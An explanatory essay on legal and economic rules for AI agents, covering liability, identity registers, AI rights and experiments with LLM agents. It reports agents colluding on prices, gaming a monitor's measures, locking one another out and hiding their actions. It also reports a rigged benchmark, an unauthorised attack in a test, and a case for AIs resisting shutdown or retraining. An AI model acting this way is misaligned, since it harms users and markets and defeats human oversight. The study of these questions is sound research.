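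Better data could settle much of the dispute. If outside shareholders voted separately on every move, their votes would show whether they expected to gain, and later share prices would show whether they were right. For AI, researchers could compare developers just above and just below the revenue threshold in New York's law, recording where they put their staff, which products they withhold, and how many serious incidents their models cause. If the regulated firms stayed, withheld no products, and had fewer incidents, the fear of driving developers away would look exaggerated. If they moved their work to places with looser rules and their models still caused harm in the places with stricter ones, Sinn's argument would look stronger.

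## What rules an economy of AI agents would need

California's and New York's AI laws bind the companies that build models, while other proposals concern AI agents themselves. Researchers suggested governing programs through property and contract before programs could make much use of either. In 1988 the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler proposed markets inside computers, where programs would own and trade processing time and storage. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that whether future robots share human values matters less than whether robots and people can accept a common law that keeps the peace and lets them trade.

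### Someone to sue

Courts and markets depend on people being able to find out who the parties are. A company that does business in an American state has to register there, and the register names someone who will accept legal papers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that no such register exists for AI agents. If an agent cheats a supplier, the supplier may be unable to find out who sent the agent.

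Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that agents will need registered identities and records of their past conduct. Agents may also need licences to work in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, with conditions on how developers train them. Someone must also be liable for what a registered agent does. The law could make a person or company liable for all of it, but courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. The employer of a human agent is also normally liable only for acts within the agent's authority. It is hard to say what lies outside the authority of an AI agent told only to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

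Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person. The agent could then own things, make contracts, sue and be sued, without any implication that it is conscious. Hadfield expects the law may move this way for the same reason it recognised corporations: tracing every deal back to the people behind it is expensive. The agent would need assets or insurance, so that a court had something to seize.

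CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes a company that people own and AIs run. In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) excerpts a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

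Legal personhood for an agent can also shield its owner from losses. Suppose an owner puts 10 coins into an agent's company, and the agent takes a gamble with an even chance of earning 100 coins or causing 200 coins of damage to other people. On average the gamble destroys 50 coins, but the owner can lose only the 10 and so expects to gain 45. Eucken's principle that whoever takes the profits must also bear the losses would rule this out. How much money the law requires the company to hold therefore matters more than whether the agent is a legal person.

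### Protocols and fenced markets

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposes shared technical systems outside any one agent. These would tie actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents deal with one another, and help people detect and undo harm. Examples include identity checks, certificates of what an agent can do, and ways to reverse a transaction. Engineers can start building these systems before a legislature acts, but they restrain only the agents that use them.

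Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, would put limits around the market as well. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade, and use "permeability" to mean how easily events inside and outside it affect each other. Agents might trade delivery slots for credits that nobody can exchange for money, so a collapse in the credits' value would not empty anyone's bank account. A completely sealed market would be useless to people, so the design has to control what crosses the boundary. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people have to set most of these controls beforehand.

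### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs rights in order to protect people. They consider systems that are roughly as capable as humans, can plan, and have goals somewhat different from their owners'. Under present law such a system is property, and its owner has good reason to replace it with one that serves the owner better. Once replaced, the AI can't pursue its goals, so it has reason to resist replacement.

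In the model, AIs and people can each attack the other side or leave it alone. Attacking an AI includes shutting it down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is people's.

| | People leave AIs alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs leave people alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, like the farmers who both arm. A fine could keep the farmers peaceful, but it does little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it.

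Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make AIs work for them, but would have to treat them better. Suppose that under this right people get 3,500 and obedient AIs get 1,500. AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. This works only if a one-sided victory is worth more than 4,000, because AIs must get over 1,000 and people over 3,000. In the table it is worth 5,000. The AIs' gains also come out of people's share, so AIs have reason to doubt that the right will last.

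Contracts work better because each exchange adds to the total. In the model, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, a party that takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so nobody trades and each side keeps 1. If a court awards damages, a cheat gets only 2, so both sides keep the agreement. A court could enforce a series of sales, such as a vaccine design for a batch of computing time, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to go to war, because the winner would be beyond its reach. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

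The calculation gives a coin earned in the last exchange the same weight as one earned in the first. If trade has a chance p of continuing after each exchange, expected earnings are 3/(1 − p), which exceeds 5,000 only when p is above 0.9994. With a lower p, the two sides can't expect to trade for long enough, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say in a note that discounting later gains would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. Agents might complete 1,667 exchanges in an afternoon, so a high p is possible. The important comparison is between the value of all future trade and that of everything an attacker could seize.

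Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. If trade would bring each side 5,001, it should trade only when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other will too. The required probability falls to 50 per cent if trade would bring 6,000, and to one in six if it would bring 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights early, while they are still too weak to demand them, as evidence that people intend to trade.

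They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. They would not give AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, because any of these rights could quickly upset the balance of power. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, and note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in countries where they have no political rights.

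### Names and records

AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, whereas a person has one body and, usually, one legal name. A merchant who cheats in Fustat can't start afresh in Sicily while still trading in Fustat. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a scheme carried out by agents running on several companies' models, and ask how many AI actors took part. One answer is 18, counting each agent with its own tasks and memory, while another treats agents that act closely enough together as one. The three authors think that for many purposes it would be enough to know which human is behind each action, which they call "thin" identity.

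Records of past conduct deter cheating less if agents can buy new names cheaply. In the example of the merchant's agent, stealing a cargo brought 18 coins and cost the thief 18 coins in future bonuses. If he could buy a clean name for 5 coins, theft would cost him only 5. Traders could respond by demanding a deposit of 18 coins from every newcomer, or by offering newcomers only small deals until they had proved themselves. Honest newcomers would bear these costs too, which would make the market less open in Eucken's sense.

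An agent may also be able to erase or falsify its own history. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can tamper with their records. This is a reason to keep the records outside the agent, as Chan and colleagues propose.

But Hadfield and Koh don't want every record to last forever. An agent may have broken one contract by accident, and if buyers always choose the longest clean record, a few old agents will get most of the business. The fishers Ostrom studied handled mistakes with small first penalties. A register could likewise let minor breaches expire and keep serious ones, provided that an owner couldn't sell an agent's good record to someone who planned to use it to cheat.

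### Property, contracts and liability

Property gives people something to build up and something to lose. An agent that owns nothing has neither, and a fine can't take more than an offender has. If an agent gains 6 coins by cheating and a court catches half of all cheats, the fine has to exceed 12 coins to deter it. A deposit slightly above 12 coins would cover that fine for one agent. But an owner who runs a thousand copies on the same deposit can gain 6,000 coins and lose little more than 12. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of deals open at any time, not just with the number of registered agents.

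Speed causes a similar problem for contracts. A human buyer who discovers a fraud can often stop the next payment, but an agent may have made thousands more payments before anyone discovers the fraud. Spending limits and delays before payment becomes final would contain the damage but would also slow honest trade.

Agents may be better than people at keeping agreements in one respect. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players who can read each other's programs can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each farmer must act through a program that the other can inspect. Both submit a program that keeps the peace if the neighbour's program is identical and arms otherwise, and each ends up with 10 sacks. A farmer who submitted a different program would face an armed neighbour and get at most 7. This arrangement needs no court and no second meeting, but each side has to be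 sure that the program it inspected is the one that will run. The same method could also help the three bakers keep their prices high.

Liability usually works by making harm expensive for whoever causes it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) doubts that penalties will reliably deter very capable agents. Developers have little reason to build agents that can lose money or access, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat of being disabled would influence it. He would prefer agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people in a working legal system do.

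An agent like that would be useful where a court can't watch, but it is hard to verify, because an agent that obeys only during tests would pass the same tests. Even an agent that follows every rule can do damage. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines telling an AI that knows all the world's laws to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that nobody foresaw, some beyond human comprehension.

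### Force and competition

The farmers' court needs bailiffs to enforce its rulings. Using force against an AI agent mostly means controlling the computers it runs on, and an agent with copies abroad may be out of reach. Hadfield proposes targeting its income instead. If the law penalised banks and shops for dealing with unregistered agents, cancelling an agent's registration would cut it off from the market without anyone having to find it. The count of Champagne used a similar threat of exclusion against merchants who had gone home to Italy.

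The register restrains only agents that need to trade lawfully. An agent that steals computing power can ignore it, just as an armed raider can ignore a boycott. Whoever controls the register can also ruin any business that depends on agents, which is the old problem of a state strong enough to rob its citizens. Kolt adds that officials with AI agents might enforce every law perfectly, punishing even the smallest breach and leaving people no room to defy an unjust law while they campaign to change it.

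Competition among people relies on rivals making different choices. If most shops in a town use the same pricing agent, that agent can end up setting the price for nearly all of them. Cartel cases generally depend on finding an agreement, but pricing algorithms can reach high prices without one. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company selling agents could profit from this, because shops would pay more for an agent that kept everyone's prices up. Identical agents also make the same mistakes. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

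AI may also remove some limits on the size of firms. Large firms struggle because managers can't absorb everything their staff know, and because staff may shirk. Hadfield and Koh think that agents that share information almost instantly and don't mind work could let a few firms spread across many industries. The proposals for this problem are the least developed, and most are for research on how to detect collusion. An authority could start by recording which firms use the same agent and treating those firms as one when it measures market concentration.

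### One agent, one vote

Players also need a way to change the rules. Suppose a trading platform lets its agents vote, and a hundred owners have one agent each. One owner proposes that the other 99 pay it 1 coin each, and loses by 99 votes to 1. If each copy of an agent gets a vote and costs a tenth of a coin, this owner can make 99 copies for 9.9 coins, win by 100 votes to 99, and collect 99 coins. The others will make copies in self-defence, so everyone will waste money on copies and the owner with the most computers will win.

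A two-thirds rule barely helps, because the owner then needs 197 copies, which cost 19.7 coins. Unanimity stops the theft, since any other owner can veto it. But Buchanan wanted those who gain from a change to compensate those who lose, and each copy could claim compensation as a separate loser.

The obvious remedy is to give each owner one vote, however many agents the owner runs. The register must then also trace companies to their owners, because one person could set up a hundred companies. Allocating votes in proportion to deposits would also make copying pointless, but it would put the rich in control. Neither solution fits a world where AIs are members in their own right, since a copy has as good a claim to a vote as the original. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to copy themselves, which would limit this problem, but their concern is that AIs could quickly outnumber people,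 and that an AI able to coordinate with many copies of itself might have less to gain from keeping the peace.

AI agents also weaken Buchanan's veil of uncertainty. The dairy farmer could accept a general ban on price supports partly because its effects were hard to predict. An owner whose agent can predict a rule's effects has less reason to accept a neutral rule, and can ask the agent to find one that looks neutral but favours the owner.

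Kolt describes three roles for AIs in law. They are subjects of law because their conduct can break it, users when they make contracts or go to court, and makers when they draft, interpret or enforce it. An agent that helps to write financial rules might loosen those that restrict its own trading. AIs have already helped to write rules for themselves. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists several Claude models among its authors, although Anthropic's staff invited them to contribute and the document is company guidance rather than law. Kolt worries that AIs could also help to write the public rules that govern them, and that a few underlying models might do most of the drafting and pass on the same biases.

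He also fears that AIs could change the rules faster than people can learn them. Adjusting rules to each case in real time would be like tossing a coin every morning to decide which side of the road to drive on.

Legislatures, on the other hand, may be too slow. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets". A government would set a required result, for example that an AI model must not make it easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would compete to devise tests, and each AI company would have to choose a regulator. Companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, which is Sinn's competition of laxity again. Hadfield would require regulators to keep showing the government that their methods achieve the result. That is feasible for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but much harder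 for a disaster that has never happened.

### Leaving without paying

The right to leave protects people against bad rulers and bad partners. But an AI agent can leave to escape its debts, while a copy stays behind and keeps trading. A market could hold each agent's deposit until the deadline for claims had passed. It could also require foreign agents to register before they deal with local customers, so that agents would gain little by moving abroad.

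Users of AI agents need to be able to switch providers more easily. Someone whose agent has years of records with one provider may find it hard to leave, even if that provider starts steering purchases towards its own partners. A right to take those records elsewhere would restore some of the competitive pressure that Eucken expected from open markets.

### When people have little to offer

All these rules depend on the stronger players gaining something by keeping them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent of the original resources, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, they can expect 76 per cent and people only 4. Both sides would still do better with peace, but on terms that leave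 people with as little as Buchanan's natural distribution would.

Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can stay valuable to AIs even if they become better than people at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. This is comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up by doing a task. An AI could likewise hire people to maintain its computers and use its own capacity for something more valuable.

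Copying weakens this argument, because an AI that can copy itself is not short of time in the way a lawyer is. It will be short of something else, such as chips or electricity, and whether the argument holds depends on which. An AI short of chips may still want to hire people, because people don't need AI chips to live. But they do need energy. If an AI can do a repair with 1 unit of electricity, and keeping a person alive to do it takes 5, an AI short of electricity loses 4 units by hiring the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails in that case.

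Rights could also speed up the loss of human control. An AI that is not yet strong enough to win a war might keep the peace, earn money, and buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed people. The eventual conflict would be worse than an early one. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as disclosing how the AI uses its computing power and improving its abilities only under human oversight. They also want people to invest in defences such as an off-switch, which would make an attack riskier for the AI even if it worked only some of the time.

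They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, but this depends on their assumption that such AIs would almost certainly attack without rights. If people can keep control by other means, or avoid building such systems, giving AIs money and legal standing adds a new danger.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control without any attack. Governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. Olson's stationary bandit showed restraint for the same reason, which would be much weaker for a ruler whose revenue came from machines. Kolt quotes the paper's warning that the legal system could become "incomprehensible to humans".

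Voters in a democracy would still have legal power over such a government, and could use it to tax machines or spread ownership of them. But Weingast's villages could restrain a ruler only because their resistance would succeed. People are therefore best placed to secure such rules while their labour and cooperation still matter.

### Keeping agents as tools

A simpler rule would keep AIs as property and make their owners pay for any harm they cause, foreseeable or not. Someone would always be answerable, which meets Rajagopalan's objection, and nobody would have to take rights away from AIs later. Owners who expect to pay will also supervise their AIs more carefully, or buy insurance from a company that requires them to. This seems the better starting point for agents whose owners can still control them, provided owners must show they can pay.

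Holding owners liable works less well when the damage exceeds what an owner or insurer could pay, or when an agent keeps running after its owner has lost control of it. Salib and Goldstein argue for giving rights to systems that can escape their owners, but a court would find it hardest to enforce the duties that come with those rights against the same systems.

They also argue that granting rights too early carries little risk, because people would unite to withdraw them if AIs did something terrible. But if people could withdraw the rights so easily, AIs would have less reason to rely on them, which would weaken the promise of peaceful trade. A rule that took rights only from AIs that had broken the law would be easier for the others to trust, but a court would first have to tell the guilty copies from the innocent ones.

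## Do AI agents keep to rules? The experiments so far

Researchers have begun to test rules on AI agents, mostly in simulated markets and towns where they can change one rule at a time. The agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and researchers usually instruct them to earn as much as they can for themselves.

### Does a written ban stop a cartel?

Two firms can collude without fixing a price if each leaves one product to the other. For example, each product's price might be 100 minus half the quantity sold, and each firm might be able to make its own product for 40 a unit and its rival's for 50. If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its own product and 27 of its rival's, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its own product, it sells 60 units and earns 1,800, while customers pay 70 a unit instead of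 about 63. Either firm could then earn another 200 by making 20 units of its rival's product, so both are tempted to cheat, as the bakers were.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a repeated game of this kind, which economists call a Cournot market. They used three models, pairing each with itself and with the other two, and ran 90 games under each of three sets of rules. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, each agent's instructions included a written ban on coordinating output or dividing the market, with a warning that someone might be monitoring its decisions. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions.

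Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of games without a rule, 44.4 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with enforced penalties. With the costs in the example, a game counted as severe if, for instance, a firm made more than about five times as much of one product as of the other. Under the written ban, the average collusion score fell for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

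The agents treated the ban much as Greif and Kingston's drivers treated the speed limit. The threat of a fine was seldom enough by itself either. The program took some action in 81 of the 90 games and issued 427 fines, so most pairs changed their behavior only after a warning or a penalty.

The program punished firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. A pair could therefore appear less collusive by making some of each product while keeping total output low and prices high. Total profits were 16 per cent lower than in games without a rule, which suggests more competition, but fines account for part of the difference. The games also had only two firms, and collusion is usually easier to sustain with fewer firms.

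Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which adding more sellers didn't prevent AI agents from colluding. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

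### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. It tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When the agents played once with no further rules, modern models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, an older model, often cooperated.

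The researchers then let agents propose contracts and vote on which one to use. Suppose the winning contract makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 2. Each player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both cooperate.

A mediator can achieve the same result without any payment. Each agent may let the mediator choose for it, knowing that the mediator will cooperate for both if both delegate and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other agent plays for itself, delegating earns the same as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

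The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved, averaged over the four games. The last column comes from a simulation in which users kept switching to whichever models earned most.

| Rule added to the game | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with a long history of past dealings | 23% | not measured |
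| New partners, with a short history | 32% | not measured |
| Same partner, repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements could have supported full cooperation, except perhaps the short history, for which the proof is weaker. In the repeated game, for example, there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, so a player could expect four more on average. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma would gain the player 1 but lose them about 4 in later rounds. The agents still reached only 59 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, partly because some models defected in the first round of the harder games.

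Reputation worked least well, which weakens the case for governing agents mainly through records of past conduct. When agents changed partners every round, they usually punished a partner who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so unlike Greif's traders, they had little reason to earn a good reputation.

The improvement in the last column is encouraging, since competition between models made cooperation more common when the rules rewarded it and less common when they didn't. But the simulation could choose only among the six models, and a developer trying to profit from the rules might build one that exploits them better.

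### Why contracts failed in a busier market

Contracts did much worse in the simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. Agents bartered with their neighbours for 200 rounds and could take a partner's goods without handing over their own. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until there were 16.

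Agents could talk under every set of rules. The score adds up the average gain per honest agent in each round.

| Rule added to talk | Score | Compared with talk alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 | +29% |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 1,352 | +12% |
| Automatic regulator | 1,288 | +7% |
| None | 1,209 | |
| Contracts | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | −9% |
| Courts | 852 | −30% |
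| Agents pay to punish others | 685 | −43% |

The results probably differ from CoopEval's mainly because the two experiments used different kinds of contract. In CoopEval, the agents voted once, and if everyone accepted the winning contract, it changed their payoffs automatically and nobody could break it. In Ng and Shen's market, two agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal, and could still break it for a penalty of 6. They broke 21.3 per cent of the contracts that came due. Another 1,448 contracts were refused or expired unanswered.

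Contracts also had less room to increase cooperation in the market. One-shot games without rules produced almost no cooperation, but agents in the market met repeatedly, remembered their partners and made 12,563 trades with talk alone. With contracts they made only 2,717. North would have called this a problem of transaction costs, because honest agents had to take extra steps to guard against cheating that often wouldn't have happened.

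But fewer trades can't fully explain the lower score. Agents with contracts made 78 per cent fewer trades but scored only 7 per cent less, so each trade must have been worth more on average. Agents with the mediator also made fewer trades (8,330) than those with talk alone, yet scored much higher.

The courts may have failed because agents misjudged the odds. Filing a complaint cost 1. A successful complaint paid 3, for a net gain of 2, while one rejected as false cost another 2, for a total loss of 3. Filing was therefore worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 60 per cent. A genuine victim should have had a better chance than that, since the court checked complaints against a public record of trades, but according to Ng and Shen, the fee and the risk still put agents off.

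Each score comes from a single run, and one test suggests how much chance can matter. The researchers attacked the mediated market with six versions of a hostile agent. The first version, instructed to sabotage the market, raised the honest agents' score by 14 per cent. Perhaps the saboteurs traded more than intended, but a difference of that size could also be luck. If so, the 7 per cent gap between contracts and talk alone means very little. The mediator's lead of 29 per cent is more convincing, especially since mediators also did well in CoopEval.

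The most damaging attack cut the score by 13.3 per cent. Its agents mentioned real trades and made up bad motives for them. An honest agent could check the trades in the public record but not the motives. A register of past conduct would have the same weakness.

Mediation had two advantages that a real mediator might not have. It was free, and the simulation itself ran it, so it never cheated.

### Will agents pay to punish?

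In Ng and Shen's market, the score was lowest when agents had to pay to punish others. Each agent could spend 1 to take 3 from one that cheated, but they tended to leave the punishing to others.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to live with such punishments, adapting the experiment in which students chose between a group with fines and one without. Seven agents running on the same model played for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each to keep or put into a common fund. The table shows some of the results. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before they answer.

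| Model | Type | Chose the group with fines | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 28% | 5.4 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |

Reasoning models contributed less on average, and several of them often avoided the group with fines. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined that group and contributed only about half its tokens, so a model that chooses strict rules doesn't necessarily cooperate under them.

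Fines probably explain little of the traditional models' success. The students punished one another more often than they gave rewards, but the traditional models mostly gave rewards, and GPT-4o almost never punished anyone. A reward cost the giver one token and delivered one token, so it only moved money between members.

The contrast between models with and without reasoning has since faded. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected in one-shot games whether or not they used reasoning. The older results are therefore not good evidence that an agent without reasoning is safer to trade with.

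Some models may barely respond to what happens during a game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family, most of them small, play another game with a common fund. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and they kept contributing even when they knew it was the last round. Punishment would do little to change how such agents play. But in a benchmark of 25 other models, which Teo cites, cooperation collapsed in the last round, so the pattern doesn't hold for language models in general.

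### Crime in a town of ten agents

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared punishing offences with making them impossible. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which ten agents running on a Grok model had all died within four days. Their own agents also ran on Grok. These agents could work, vote and talk, but they could also hit, intimidate or rob one another and burn down buildings.

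When a program blocked these four actions before they took effect, there were no offences. In the same study, five runs without enforcement had 191 offences, and two versions in which offences could be reported and punished had 267 and 260. Few victims reported offences, because they had to walk to the police station to do so.

The researchers then let agents report from anywhere. In one version, witnesses had to support a report, and 42 per cent of reports succeeded. In the other, a signed record of every action supplied the proof, and 92 per cent succeeded. There were 118 offences with the record and 154 without it. The agents' instructions also told them how likely proof was, so the difference may come from those instructions as well as from the agents' experience.

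One agent committed 86 per cent of the offences in that study. Its instructions told it to stir up conflict, and after a punishment it typically offended again within an hour of simulated time. The researchers conclude that punishment did not change its behaviour, but another explanation, based on their own rough arithmetic, is that the expected penalty was too low to deter it. Intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Only about a third of offences led to a report, so even if every report were proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain. More than 38 per cent of victims or witnesses would have had to report intimidation for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

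The experiment therefore doesn't show whether this agent would have ignored a penalty that made offending unprofitable. It might have, since it was instructed to value conflict for its own sake. The other nine agents committed 11 offences when proof was certain and 28 when it was not, which suggests that they did respond to the penalty.

### When the enforcer cheats

In all these experiments an honest program kept the records and imposed the penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed that assumption in a further study by dividing the ten agents among three organisations and letting one organisation host the town. The host refused forbidden actions, kept the only record and judged every complaint.

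In some runs the host let its own agents commit offences, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. The researchers programmed this cheating, so no AI agent chose it. They compared this setup with a shared record that each organisation checked for itself. With the shared record, an agent's action took effect only if every organisation except its own accepted it, and an agent could be convicted only if every organisation except its own agreed. They ran each version five times.

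| Who checks | Does one organisation cheat? | Offences | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No | 0 | None filed |
| Host | Yes | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All organisations | No | 0 | None filed |
| All organisations | Yes | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The simpler system worked just as well when the host was honest, but when the host was dishonest, innocent agents were punished 55 times and all 42 complaints about real offences failed.

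The researchers designed the shared record, and they say its success in this test followed from its design. The cheating organisation never had a say over its own agents' actions, and one honest organisation was enough to reject a false report. The study therefore demonstrates how the system works more than it tests whether the system can fail.

The design also has drawbacks that these runs didn't measure. It gives each organisation a veto over the others' agents. The cheating organisation applied the rules honestly to the others' actions, but it could have refused all of them and stopped the town. Buchanan and Tullock expected this sort of hold-out under unanimity. Requiring only two of the three organisations to agree would remove the single veto but make it easier for two to act against the third. Two dishonest organisations might already be able to convict the third by vouching for a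 false report, unless somebody noticed that the signed entry was missing. The organisations also still relied on the simulation to carry out their decisions.

The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host or deter it. The two honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. They didn't retaliate, and nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the town's rules allowed this. Two simulated days may be too short for agents to organise the joint resistance that Weingast had in mind.

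### Bargains without a referee

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their tasks clash and nobody has told them who should win. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language. They shared a computer system and didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials for each model.

Every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid one another's work, locked one another out and tried to hide what they were doing. Most trials with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended either with one agent winning by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98 per cent of trials ended in a truce, in which the agents typically cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

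That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some trials one agent locked out the others first and restored their access later. The truce in those trials depended on the winner's goodwill, which is weaker protection than a rule that prevents lockouts.

In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by comparing how well each version of the program performed, and that the losers would give way. One agent, which was using the language Rust, looked for measures that seemed neutral but on which Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". The other agents accepted the contest, lost, and gave up the tasks their users had set.

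Buchanan's veil of uncertainty was missing here, because one agent could tell which measures would favour it. The others agreed anyway. If each agent had proposed a measure and one had been drawn at random, no agent could have been sure that its own would be used. A random draw still wouldn't have solved the other problem, which is that the users hadn't agreed to any of this.

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without trying to harm one another. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents sent jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. They had no way to coordinate, and each kept sending requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Copies of one model tend to choose the same plan at the same time, so a plan that would work for one agent can fail because all of them try it.

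### Votes for work

A ruler can also make a bad situation fairer or less fair, depending on what the office controls. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave each group of six agents three paid puzzles a day. Agents needed the pay, in units called energy, to keep running. Twelve of the groups held elections. In six of them, the winner decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the winner had no power and a program assigned the puzzles at random.

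Inequality was 0.085 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the six worlds where the election winner controlled the work. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. The elected agents gave themselves more of the work. As Tullock would have expected, agents in those six worlds promised access to work ten times and traded votes for access three times, while agents in the worlds with powerless winners did neither.

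But the powerful winners also did some good. Work went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest stretch an agent went without work was a day and a half shorter on average. Random allocation treated agents more alike overall but didn't ensure that each got regular work. A rule limiting how many puzzles the winner could keep might have preserved some of the benefit, but the researchers didn't test one.

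Four other worlds kept the elections and the winner's control of the work but let agents keep running even without energy. Agents almost stopped giving each other energy. They still competed for office and made 36 promises of access to work, of which they kept 9. The prospect of controlling scarce work was enough to sustain political competition even when nobody's survival depended on it.

### What carries over to deployed agents

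Results about how particular models behave go out of date quickly. The gap between reasoning and traditional models faded within a year, and newer Claude models reached truces far more often than older ones. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a similar change in replays of an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent began an unauthorised attack during a test. That model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. A percentage from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to an agent on sale now, though the next model won't necessarily behave better.

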